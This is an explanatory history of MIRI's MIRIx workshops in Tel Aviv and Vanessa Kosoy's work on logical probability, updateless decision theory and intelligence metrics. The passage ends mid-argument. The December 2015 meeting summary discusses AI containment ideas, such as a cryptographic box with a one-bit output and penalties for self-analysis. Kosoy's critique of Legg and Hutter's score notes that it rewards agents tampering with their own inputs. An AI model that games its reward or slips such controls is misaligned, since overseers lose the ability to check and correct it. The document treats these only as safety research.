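# The MIRIx group in Tel Aviv and Vanessa Kosoy's session reports

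## The MIRIx programme and the Tel Aviv group

MIRIx was a programme through which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, paid the expenses of small AI safety workshops that people organised in their own cities. It began in May 2014, and MIRI had discontinued it by 2024. One MIRIx group met in Tel Aviv and worked mainly on decision theory and on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its two organisers, wrote up sessions in numbered reports.

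In those years MIRI worked on what was called "Friendly AI", the problem of building an AI system that is far more capable than people but still acts in their interests. The worry, as MIRI put it in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), was that human intelligence had produced the tools by which people control their surroundings, and that a system smarter than the best human minds would probably develop tools and strategies of its own. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published that June, MIRI set three goals: more research, more researchers, and the money for both.

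MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014, and according to its *2014 review* (2015) it had several open problems and very few people available to work on them. Its workshops had produced results and two new hires, but newcomers found it hard to contribute without better tutorials and more time with the problems beforehand. So MIRI planned to keep its research workshops mostly for veterans (it held only one in 2014) and to find and train new people by other means. The strategic plan lists MIRIx under recruiting.

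### How MIRIx worked

MIRI (2014) announced the programme on 29 May. Mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could apply, and MIRI offered to reimburse the organisers' expenses. It set few requirements for the format. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI papers together over snacks, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one approach. In some cases a MIRI research fellow would join the first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

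MIRI said it funded MIRIx groups to get more people to learn and think about AI safety problems, and to find researchers it could invite to its main workshops or hire. A group that never proved anything could therefore still be a success for MIRI if it produced one good researcher.

By March 2015, MIRIx had 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop. MIRI had contracted a participant, James Cook, to help run the programme and was starting to pay especially productive participants for part-time remote research. Its last list has 15 groups, including those in Kagoshima, Fort Collins and Tel Aviv. The closing notice thanks past organisers and participants but gives no reason for the closure.

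MIRIx events varied a great deal. In Seattle, in August 2014, Quinn Maurmann spent most of a weekend teaching model theory and the theorems of Gödel and Löb, with problem sets, before the group started on a MIRI paper on probabilistic logic. Attendees described the weekend in *MIRIxVancouver workshop* (2014), a mailing-list thread in which a would-be host also passed on advice from Patrick LaVictoire, later a MIRI researcher. He suggested gathering at least four people, starting with one weekend from noon to five, bringing snacks and finishing with a silly ritual. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford hosted a MIRIx workshop where nearly all the attendees, including Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano, already worked on such questions professionally.

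### The organisers

An older version of MIRI's list names Joshua Fox and Vanessa Kosoy as the contacts for Tel Aviv. Fox had lectured to Israeli audiences on AI risk from around 2010 to 2012, when, as Fox (2016) recalled in *Talk on AI X-risk at Generalist Engineer*, he was "introducing a weird idea at the fringe of ideaspace". He stopped once the idea began to gain acceptance worldwide, then resumed in 2016 with a talk for engineers in the Tel Aviv startup scene. The Generalist Engineer, which hosted the talk, included a biography of him in *What's worrying Elon Musk?* It says he had been a MIRI research associate and had published papers in peer-reviewed journals and a popular article in the Israeli science magazine *Galileo*.

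Kosoy was on the technical side. She was a MIRI research associate by the end of 2015. She describes herself as an AI alignment researcher based in Israel, supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, who works on a "learning-theoretic agenda". This agenda approaches alignment through the mathematical theory of learning. The two stayed in touch professionally, and at the end of 2023 both sat on the board of ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit.

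### Decision theory, updateless decision theory and logical uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Suppose an office worker reads that people who use the stairs live longer, but this is only because a strong constitution, fixed from birth, makes people both take the stairs and live long. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so it gives the worker no reason to skip the lift. Evidential decision theory, its traditional rival, recommends the act after which one should expect things to go best. At least in its simple form, it favours the stairs, because climbing them would be good news about the worker's constitution. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* has compact definitions of both theories.

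Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the whole policy that looks best given its initial beliefs, and does not revise that choice after observing something. Suppose a neighbour tosses a coin. On heads, she gives you her spare concert ticket, but only if she judges that you would have done her washing-up on tails. On tails, she asks you to wash up. The coin lands tails. You can no longer get the ticket and would gain nothing by washing up, so a person who reasons only from the present situation goes home. A UDT agent washes up because that policy was the better bet before the toss, provided that the neighbour is a good judge of character and the ticket is worth more than an hour of washing-up.

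Philosophers and MIRI's researchers know a harsher version of this, with money and a very reliable predictor, as counterfactual mugging. The central question, still disputed, is whether one should pay for a prize one can no longer win. *Coherent Care*, a recent post defending UDT, starts from friends of the writer who remain unconvinced. It is also questionable whether UDT is a theory in the mathematician's sense. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described it as "never fully mathematically formalized".

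Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that logic or arithmetic already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. For example, a shopper who has seen the price of everything in a full basket has all the information needed to calculate the total, but may still think it only 70 per cent likely that the bill will stay under fifty pounds. Similarly, a far-off digit of pi is either odd or even, but before anyone computes it, the sensible probability of "odd" seems to be one half. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it typically assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of every belief. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that Bayesian reasoning makes this assumption at its most basic step, because one must know what a hypothesis implies before saying how probable it makes some evidence.

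MIRI had a practical motive for studying the gap. In a 2016 document published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI representative argued that a theory of reasoning under limited deduction would make it easier to design AI systems whose reasoning people understand in a principled way.

The two subjects meet if the neighbour replaces her coin with a digit of pi. Nobody has computed the digit, so beforehand the bet looks just like the coin toss. Afterwards, she asks the agent to do the washing-up because of an arithmetical fact. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares this, from the standpoint of the agent's own algorithm, to "being asked to pay up because 2+2=4". To stay updateless, the agent has to keep caring about a logically impossible world in which the digit came out the other way. Applying UDT to problems of this kind first requires specifying the agent's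 initial probabilities for mathematical statements.

### The meetings

The MIRIx group grew out of LessWrong Israel, the local branch of an online community concerned with reasoning and AI, which had met regularly since about 2013, usually in Google's Tel Aviv offices. Its meetings already touched on the same material. The programme for 30 April 2014 covered AI, existential risk and decision theories. The next day, an attendee commented under the notice, *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014), that "12 or so people" had come and that the evening had greatly improved their understanding of UDT. On 28 May the group was due to hear the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on approaches to AI risk. Joshua Fox posted the invitation, *Prof. Roman Yampolskiy on approaches to AGI risk, Tel Aviv* (2014), and Kosoy, under her username Squark, booked the table for dinner. MIRI announced MIRIx on 29 May.

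Fox called a LessWrong meetup for Thursday 26 June at 19:00 to prepare for "an upcoming MIRIx session". (The notice, *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2014), lists Kosoy and "me" as contacts, and the number for "me" is the one in Fox's May invitation.) The company VisionMap lent its offices in Ramat Gan, next door to Tel Aviv. The plan was to hear short talks on open problems in Friendly AI and then choose some to work on. Like most of what survives about the group, the notice records what was planned but not who attended.

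The session was scheduled for Friday 18 July 2014 at the Tel Aviv Makers Insurgence, a workshop space on Kibbutz Galuyot Street. The organisers, who wrote as "we" without giving names, announced in *MIRIx Tel-Aviv* (2014) that it would cover how to assign probabilities to sentences of expressive logics, for use in UDT and in an "updateless" measure of intelligence based on UDT. They used a joke to distinguish the workshop from the "regular Tel-Aviv meetups". Invitations to those meetups, including *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014) for 10 July, said that guests might discover how to build a friendly AI running on cold fusion ("well probably not"). In the workshop notice, the organisers apologised to anyone still waiting, since cold fusion did not yet exist. Readers needed to have seen the earlier invitations to get the joke, so the organisers evidently expected much the same audience.

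The LessWrong group's meetups also drew on MIRIx's people and subjects. The meetup of 7 August, three weeks after the workshop, was a games night, but its notice, also called *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* (2014), included plans to continue a mailing-list discussion of Friendly AI. By May 2015 the group was meeting every two weeks, alternating lectures with social evenings. *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2015) lists short talks by both MIRIx contacts for 23 June 2015, including one by Fox comparing the outlook of Ray Kurzweil's followers with that of MIRI's.

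Judging by its label, Vladimir Slepnev's talk of Tuesday 4 August 2015 belongs with these lectures, since the notice did not mention MIRIx. *Logical Counterfactuals, Tel Aviv* (2015) announced the talk for 19:00 at Google's offices, while Slepnev was visiting the city, though an automatic header gives the time as three the next morning. The subject was nevertheless a MIRI research topic, and Slepnev had been a visiting researcher at MIRI in 2014. He also published on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical work on the theory of agents.

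A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. Such claims matter for decision theory when a program that can inspect its own code must choose between two actions. To compare the actions, the program has to suppose that it takes each one. But its output is a fixed mathematical fact, so if it outputs "left", supposing that it outputs "right" contradicts arithmetic. Anything follows from a contradiction, including absurd reasons for choosing left.

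The clearest case of a public lecture leading to a MIRIx session came that autumn. Kosoy invited Yoav Hollander, who had invented a language for verifying computer chips, to speak at Google on 27 October 2015. *Tel Aviv: Hardware Verification and FAI* (2015) announced the talk. In his abstract, Hollander admitted that he had no solution for verifying a Friendly AI and warned against "magical thinking", the assumption that a foolproof method will appear in time because people need one. On 18 December, evidently of the same year, Aur Saraf hosted a three-hour meeting to pursue the subject. *MIRIx Israel, Meeting summary* gives a proper record of this meeting and lists eight people as present: Hollander, Kosoy, Saraf, Joshua Fox, Benjamin Fox, Ofer Mustigman, Matan Mor and Eli Sennesh.

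They began with a suggestion from a 2008 article by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI safety researchers should learn from engineers who prove a chip correct. Hollander replied that engineers can prove much less than outsiders suppose. They can barely prove even floating-point division correct, and proofs about larger systems rest on narrow assumptions about inputs and surroundings. Most verification consists of running simulations against test cases.

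Kosoy then surveyed the research on AI safety, dividing it into three parts: checking the modules of a system, making sure that the system keeps pursuing its intended goal as it grows stronger, and choosing a goal that fits human values. The second part included the idea of running an AI inside a cryptographic box. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so the AI could search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and pass it to a proof checker inside the box. The only output would be a single bit confirming that a proof exists, so nobody outside would see the proof or anything else the AI had produced.

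Saraf proposed a more modest tool that would test a proposed goal for ten simple kinds of perverse outcome. A researcher might learn that the AI would have turned everyone into paperclips, fix the fault, and then learn that the repaired version would have frozen everyone. After a few rounds, the researcher might start to worry. Kosoy thought the real danger was a developer who runs an unfinished system for a few minutes just to see what happens, and a standard test kit might at least slow that person down. The participants had not set out to find theorems and produced none, but the meeting achieved its stated aim of producing a list of research directions.

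Eight people was a respectable turnout for MIRIx. The session at the University of Waterloo in Canada on 7 February 2015 drew four, according to the *MIRIxUW workshop report* that Eisenstat (2015) sent to the local mailing list that night. Their three texts were Benja Fallenstein's model of UDT with a concrete prior over logical statements, Abram Demski's paper on logical prior probability, and Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, which took up most of the day. The subject was close to the one the Tel Aviv group had announced seven months earlier. The four worked through one definition from Christiano's paper until they saw why it belonged in the rule for updating beliefs, and Sam Eisenstat explained why priors much like Fallenstein's are "dogmatic", meaning certain about matters that they ought to leave open. Eisenstat also concluded that the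 group needed to learn more first-order logic before going much further, and offered to lecture on it.

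## The July 2014 workshop: probabilities for mathematical statements

*Meetup : MIRIx Tel-Aviv* sets one problem for the July workshop, "how to take probabilities over sentences in expressive logics". An expressive logic is a formal language rich enough to describe what computer programs do. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any program, one can write an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the program stops and prints 7.

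The organisers cited no papers, but their wording is very close to the title *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012), so they probably knew that work. They wanted these probabilities for Kosoy's own intelligence metrics, which she had described in LessWrong posts earlier that year. In those posts she borrowed her treatment of logical uncertainty from other people and wrote that one remaining problem would need a more sophisticated treatment, which is probably why the workshop took up the topic.

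### Coherence, and why no program achieves it

Write P(A) for the probability of a sentence A. Researchers usually ask an assignment of probabilities to meet these conditions, for all sentences A and B:

- P(A) = 1 if the axioms prove A.
- P(A) = 0 if the axioms refute A.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last condition, additivity, is the ordinary rule that the chance of rain equals the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind. An assignment that meets all the conditions is called "coherent".

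Together, the conditions are much more demanding than they look. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why, using a procedure that goes through every sentence of the language in order. If the sentences accepted so far already settle the next one, the procedure skips it. Otherwise it tosses a coin, weighted by the probability of the new sentence given the accepted ones, and accepts either the sentence or its negation. The result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence of the language, and the chance that A comes out true is exactly P(A). A coherent assignment is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories.

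Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the conditions as written do not require "A and B" to have the same probability as "B and A". One commenter proposed fixing this by requiring logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. This makes the condition on refutable sentences redundant. If C is a contradiction, "C and C" and "C and not C" are both equivalent to C, so additivity gives P(C) = P(C) + P(C), and therefore P(C) = 0.

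No program can compute a coherent assignment for arithmetic. Suppose one could, to any required accuracy. Then a program R could use quining, a technique by which a program refers to its own source code, to construct the sentence S, "R prints 0". R calculates P(S) to within a quarter, then prints 1 if the estimate is above one half and 0 otherwise.

R always finishes, and arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes, because a record of the run amounts to a proof. If R prints 0, S is a theorem and P(S) is 1, so the estimate was at least three quarters and R must have printed 1. If R prints 1, the axioms refute S and P(S) is 0, so the estimate was at most a quarter and R must have printed 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the assumed program cannot exist. The argument does not use additivity, so dropping that condition would not help.

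According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), when a reasoner tries to learn about mathematics in the standard Bayesian way, starting from a range of computable hypotheses, that range "doesn't even contain a single correct hypothesis".

A coherent assignment could not represent a bettor's uncertainty about a digit of pi, even if it were available without any computation. A finite calculation settles whether the digit is even, so "the digit is even" is either provable or refutable, and its coherent probability is 1 or 0. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe a coherent assignment as the knowledge a reasoner would have after thinking forever. Such a reasoner would be unsure only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

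### What an approximation gives up

One approach is to write a program whose estimates approach a coherent assignment in the limit. Abram Demski proposed such a program in 2012. However, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that convergence doesn't constrain any particular estimate. The program could give "the digit is even" a probability of 0.9 on Monday and 0.2 on Tuesday, calculate the digit on Wednesday, and still have a coherent limit, which doesn't help anyone who has to bet on Tuesday. Requiring certainty about every theorem with a short proof doesn't solve the problem, because the program can still assign any probability to a theorem until it reaches the proof.

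In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, from early 2014, Kosoy used an approximation that does constrain the early estimates. When she started writing, she thought it might be new, but she then saw that it was essentially Benja Fallenstein's. A fair coin is tossed for every sentence to decide whether it counts as true. If the results contain a contradiction of length n or less, all the coins are tossed again, until no such contradiction remains. $P_n(A)$ is the probability that A ends up true.

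Suppose a short proof shows that A implies B, and nothing else connects them. The check rules out one of the four possible pairs of truth values, "A true, B false". B is true in two of the remaining three and A in one, so B gets probability 2/3 and A gets 1/3. As n grows, every theorem eventually reaches probability 1. A sentence longer than n symbols stays at 1/2, because it cannot appear in a contradiction of at most n symbols.

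This method gives up additivity. Before any checking, it treats A, "A and B" and "A and not B" as three separate coin tosses with probability 1/2 each, although the last two probabilities should add up to the first. An agent that bets at these odds will pay 50p each for two tickets, one worth £1 if "A and B" is true and the other worth £1 if "A and not B" is true, and will sell a £1 ticket on A for 50p. It loses 50p whatever the truth is, because the payouts cancel. A larger n removes simple guaranteed losses like this one but leaves those that take longer to find. According to *Embedded Agency*, only a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs can avoid them all. One idea behind *Logical Induction* (2016), a later MIRI paper, was to rule out only the guaranteed losses that a bookmaker could find quickly.

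Some coherent limits are better than others, and it is hard to say which one to aim for. Kosoy guessed that if arithmetic proves a claim separately for each number, the probability of the general claim should approach 1, even when the general claim has no proof. This seems reasonable, since mathematicians also become more confident as they check more cases. A commenter replied with a theorem that Will Sawin had proved at a MIRI workshop. If the probabilities converge and every true claim of the form "for every n" approaches 1, then some true claim of the next level of complexity, "for every m there is an n", approaches 0. Sawin and Demski also showed that no program can even approximate the assignment that Hutter and colleagues had defined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, report this result and add that the alternatives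 from Demski and Paul Christiano do not seem fully satisfactory either.

Soares and Fallenstein then wrote a separate survey, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, there was still no satisfactory theory of the subject. Eisenstat (2015), in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, recommended the survey to the Waterloo group for its list of eight properties one might want from a logical prior. A logical prior is a starting assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements. He wanted the group to discuss which known priors had which properties.

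### The bet on a digit of pi

Updateless decision theory adds a requirement about when the agent forms its probabilities. Suppose a reliable predictor can calculate a digit of pi that is too far out for the agent to calculate yet. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The bet comes from *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, with odd and even swapped here.

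Let p be the agent's probability that the digit is even. A policy of paying when asked is then worth

$$10{,}000\,p - 100\,(1-p)$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. With p = 0.5, paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. Suppose instead that a trustworthy friend with a large computer has said that the digit is odd, and p has dropped to 0.005. Paying is now worth $50 − $99.50, a loss of $49.50. The policies break even at p = 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. The agent does not need a precise probability here, since any figure comfortably above one per cent leads to the same choice.

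Now suppose the agent calculates the digit before it chooses. It finds that the digit is odd, so p falls to 0, paying is worth minus $100, and it refuses. An agent that always reasons like this never pays, but the predictor can foresee the refusal, so the agent never collects the $10,000 either. By the agent's own estimate before the calculation, refusing loses it an expected $4,950.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* sharpens the conflict by having the agent write a successor. The agent cannot calculate the digit, but the program it writes will be able to. For this bet, the agent only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or declining the bet at p = 0.5. The agent will therefore write a program that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is odd. To avoid regretting its own design, the agent needs a logical prior that it fixes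 before the calculation and keeps afterwards.

An agent that keeps its old probability should still make use of the digit. Suppose someone offers $10 for naming the digit's parity correctly and charges $10 for a mistake. An agent that stays at 0.5 values this offer at zero, though it could calculate the digit and be sure of winning. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from September 2013, adopts Wei Dai's suggestion that the agent use its old probabilities to choose which program to run next, instead of choosing an answer directly. The agent then runs "calculate the digit, then name its parity", because that program earns $10 whatever the digit is. In the predictor's bet, "pay if asked" is still the best choice.

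Some commenters doubted that it makes sense to ask what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was odd if the digit is in fact even, since a competent agent would never have verified that. In the original post, the predictor replaces the part of the agent's code that calculates the digit with the wrong answer, then runs the result. One critic objected that the outcome then depends on how the predictor changes the code, and that nobody can say how an agent would behave if 1 were even. The critic added that the problem disappears if the predictor only works out what the agent would do when *told* that the digit is odd. This is a good fix, but it works only for agents that believe what the predictor tells them.

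The need for a prior from before the calculation persisted after the workshop. A later post, *Open problem*, poses the problem of finding a computable "thin" prior that includes only a fixed set of logical facts but still gives sensible answers about what would follow from each possible action.

### Kosoy's intelligence metrics

The other use that the organisers had in mind was measuring intelligence. Kosoy started from a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

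$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is an agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far, and μ runs over all computable environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, gets the highest score.

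In *Intelligence metrics and decision theories*, Kosoy listed five faults in this score. It allows the agent unlimited computing power. It places the agent outside the world, so nothing in the world, such as a falling anvil, can damage it. It rewards what the agent observes, which favours agents that tamper with their own inputs. If an arbitrary goal replaces the reward, some goals are so easy that a very simple agent gets the highest possible score. Finally, the score takes so much computation that natural selection, which produced intelligence, could never have measured it.

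Kosoy's remedy was to score programs on a particular machine. The intelligence of a program q becomes the value of a decision, the one a programmer faces when asking what to load into a robot. That means choosing a decision theory. Evidential decision theory gives q credit for worlds that merely tend to produce robots running q. Causal decision theory imagines that a "divine intervention" has put q into the robot, and it does badly when someone has predicted the program in advance. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts a large sum in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. A program that scores well on the causal version takes both boxes and finds the large sum missing. Kosoy therefore turned to updateless decision theory. (Her first attempt used the best least-squares prediction of utility that a program could make within a time limit, an idea close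 to her later work.)

Kosoy uses logical probability because she represents a whole world as the output of a program. Which q the robot contains is then a mathematical fact, so a world where it contains a different q is a logical counterfactual. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, she handled these counterfactuals with the coin-toss probabilities $P_n$, using the largest n that does not rule out that the robot contains q.

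Kosoy was soon dissatisfied with that version. It gave extra weight to worlds in which the robot's hardware behaved as designed for about t steps, and nobody knew how to set t. An agent that noticed even a small early fault in its hardware would have lost all grounds for trusting its own mind. The weighting was also a kind of updating, which the theory was supposed to avoid. In a follow-up on 8 March 2014, four months before the workshop, she proposed a new formula:

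$$I_U(q) = E_T\big[\,E_D\big[\,E_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big]\;\big|\;N\,\big]$$

Each E is an average over one kind of uncertainty. The other symbols are:

- **q**, the program to be scored, and $I_U(q)$, its score for the goal U.
- **N**, the rules of an ideal version of the machine, which nothing outside can break. Its sensors may receive anything.
- **T**, a random program that generates X(T), the history of an ideal universe containing this machine. Shorter programs are more likely, and only those that respect N count.
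- **Q**, a function that reads off which program the ideal machine contains.
- **D**, a random program that generates Y(D), the history of the physical universe. Shorter programs are again more likely, but there is no other restriction.
- **U**, the goal, a computable function that gives each physical history a value between 0 and 1.
- **L**, logical uncertainty.

For each choice of D and T, we suppose that the ideal machine contains q and estimate how good the physical history is. The score is the average of these estimates. No physical cause connects the two universes, but T can serve as a rough model of how robots in the physical universe get their programs, so supposing something about the ideal machine gives us information about its imperfect physical copies. This method also deals with the anvil, because the machine is unbreakable only in the ideal universe and the score depends on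 what happens in the physical one.

For $E_L$, Kosoy used the random proofs described in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. The method writes the value of U as a binary fraction. For each digit, it generates random strings of bits and keeps only those that encode a proof of "if the machine contains q, this digit is 1" or "if the machine contains q, this digit is 0". The share of the kept strings that prove the first statement is the probability that the digit is 1. $E_L$ is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by its digit's place value.

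When the machine does not contain q, the supposition is false and both statements have proofs. But a proof that exploits the falsehood must establish what the machine does contain, which usually makes it long, and every extra bit halves the chance of generating a proof at random. If the natural proof gives 1 and the shortest proof of 0 that exploits the falsehood is ten bits longer, the digit is 1 with probability of about 0.999, ignoring all other proofs. The method relies on natural proofs being shorter, which is plausible in simple cases but not guaranteed in general.

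The same post has a version that measures intelligence without choosing a goal in advance. In this version, the machine reads its goal from a storage device when it starts up. The drawback is that U has to give a value to every possible physical history, including those with unfamiliar physics. Kosoy's example was an agent whose goal concerns patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One can translate any history into such a grid, apply the agent's goal to the cells that obey the rules, and give the remaining cells some fixed value. She later wrote about such goals at more length in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*.

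### Objections in the comments

The first of the 2014 posts drew a long discussion. One commenter said that a real agent could only use proofs of limited length, so the details of an idealised scheme did not matter much. Kosoy replied that she was defining a function to evaluate agents, and that it was uncomputable, like Legg and Hutter's. This is a fair defence of a definition, but she had criticised Legg and Hutter's score partly because nature could not have measured it, and that criticism also applies to hers. She had already admitted in *Intelligence metrics and decision theories* that her first proposal did not solve this problem.

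Another commenter argued that the probabilities of undecidable sentences might never converge as n grows, because new contradictions keep turning up. In the commenter's example, a single contradiction could move a probability from 0.50 to about 0.57, however late it appeared. Kosoy could neither prove nor disprove convergence in general, but she answered that it did not matter as long as the goal was computable, since the axioms would then eventually determine every digit of its value.

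A third worry was that an agent whose built-in model describes the world classically might never discover quantum mechanics. Kosoy thought it could. A hypothesis in her scheme includes both a theory of the world and a translation into the terms of the built-in model. Quantum mechanics reproduces classical behaviour at large scales, so it would pass the test.

Kosoy conceded more on self-trust, agreeing that her metric only moved the problem into the choice of formal system. The problem is that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own soundness, so an agent that reasons in one may be unable to trust its own conclusions, or those of a successor built the same way. In the March follow-up she wrote that solving this would take a more sophisticated model of logical uncertainty, which she thought she could formulate.

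A commenter whose work Kosoy had cited admitted putting off reading the follow-up for several days because it seemed to require memorising "an alphabet's worth of abbreviations". Kosoy wrote the next version in words and held back the notation until she needed it for the final formula.

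## The numbered reports and Kosoy's later work on the same problems

None of the numbered posts titled "MIRIx Israel, Report" has turned up. The available write-up, *MIRIx Israel, Meeting summary*, is unnumbered. Joshua Fox wrote it from Aur Saraf's notes. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates it to 31 December 2015, thirteen days after the meeting with the chip verifier Yoav Hollander.

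Besides the cryptographic box, Fox's summary includes several safety ideas from Kosoy's survey, such as building AIs that are good at mathematics but have no knowledge of physics, and penalising an AI for analysing itself. Hollander asked the group to concentrate on drones and self-driving cars, because verifying a general AI was much harder. The most advanced tests of self-driving cars replayed sensor recordings from real roads and added events such as a pedestrian jumping in front of the car. Testers know in advance that the car should not hit the pedestrian, but the group saw no fully automatic way to spot a perverse outcome that nobody had thought of, even for the simple robots of the day. Saraf's proposed checker could therefore have caught only the faults its writers had listed.

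Kosoy's own posts went further into decision theory. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, she considered which part of the world is the agent if the whole world is the output of a program. This question had already come up in her work on intelligence metrics.

### The trouble with source code

To compare policies, a UDT agent has to know which parts of the world depend on its choice. In the usual version, it uses quining and counts as itself anything that runs its own source code. One can write the rule as

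$$A(x) = f^*(x), \qquad f^* = \arg\max_f\; E[\,U \mid A \text{ computes } f\,]$$

Here A is the agent, x is its input, and f is a policy, which gives an output for every possible input. U is the utility of the world, and E is an average over the agent's logical uncertainty.

Kosoy objected that people don't seem to have access to their own source code, so they can't use the rule. Also, a programmer who puts an AI into a robot knows where the AI is, so Kosoy saw no reason to let the AI think it might be something else with the same code.

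Her main example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, the predictor, Omega, puts $1,000,000 in one box only if its simulation of the player leaves the other, which holds $1,000. In the variant, which Kosoy called the "UDT anti-Newcomb problem", Omega ignores the player and simulates a UDT agent in the player's place. The payoffs are:

| | Player takes one box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
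| **Simulated agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Simulated agent takes both** | $0 | $1,000 |

A UDT player finds its own code in Omega's simulation, so the variant looks to it just like the original problem. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because Omega has filled the second box based on what a UDT agent would do. A UDT agent that foresaw this would rewrite itself to follow some other theory. Kosoy took this as a sign that something was wrong with the usual form of UDT, not as an argument for causal decision theory. She added links to earlier discussions after a commenter pointed out that he had already posed the example.

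### Identity by origin

Kosoy's remedy was to have the agent identify itself by what produced it, which she called its "precursor". This could be a programmer, or an earlier version of the agent that rewrote itself. The agent works out what would have been best for the precursor to produce, then acts as that product would. In the formula, "A computes f" becomes "the precursor's product computes f", and the agent no longer needs its source code.

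This simple version can still fail. Suppose Omega simulates an agent that follows the new rule, but doesn't run the precursor. Let $q_1$ be the player's probability that the simulated agent takes one box, supposing that the precursor's product takes one box. Let $q_2$ be the same probability, supposing that the product takes both. The two choices are then worth

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q_1 \qquad\quad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q_2 + 1{,}000$$

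dollars. Nothing the precursor does can affect Omega's simulation, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ ought to be equal, and taking both boxes ought to be worth $1,000 more. But the player may suspect, correctly, that the precursor's product follows the new rule too. Supposing that the product takes one box is then evidence that the rule recommends one box, which makes $q_1$ larger than $q_2$. If the difference is more than 0.001, the player takes one box and misses $1,000.

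To remove this false link, Kosoy had the agent suppose that the precursor produced a lookup table, which is a list pairing each input with an output. An entry of "take one box" is no evidence about what any process of reasoning would recommend, so $q_1$ equals $q_2$ and the player takes both boxes. If Omega instead runs the precursor and simulates whatever comes out, it simulates the supposed table. Then $q_1$ is 1 and $q_2$ is 0, so the player takes one box, as it should in the original problem.

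Lookup tables are too large for any realistic agent. With inputs of only 300 bits, a table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kosoy therefore replaced tables with programs. But the best program might be one that runs this same search, in which case the search would never end. She therefore added a time limit. The agent spends part of its time searching for a good program and the rest running it, and its estimates allow for the time spent searching. This is wasteful because the agent ignores its actual input until the search is over.

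An agent could save effort by working out only how to respond to the input it has received, but it would then do badly on problems where its responses to different inputs have to fit together. Suppose two copies of an agent, told that they are number one and number two, get a prize only if they choose different doors. Without a plan for both numbers, neither copy has a good reason to prefer either door. Kosoy's last version brings quining back to deal with this. The agent, which must be able to read its own code, supposes that the precursor built the agent itself, with one fixed response added at the front. She hoped that copies with different inputs would then take each other into account.

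The precursor also had a practical purpose. UDT takes in a fixed number of bits and puts out a fixed number, but a real AI would have continuous streams of both and would need a formal description of its own hardware. No programmer could write a formal model of herself into the machine, so Kosoy planned to use a generic precursor, an average over all theories of physics that contain the described hardware, with simpler theories counting for more. Her metric of March 2014 averaged over histories of an ideal machine in a similar way.

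### Arguments about the remedy

Kosoy used the name "XDT" for the correct decision theory, whatever it turns out to be, and asked what an XDT agent should do if Omega simulates XDT. She answered that it should take both boxes and leave with $1,000. A commenter called Manfred objected that an XDT agent could take one box and get $1,000,000 instead, because Omega's simulated agent would also take one box.

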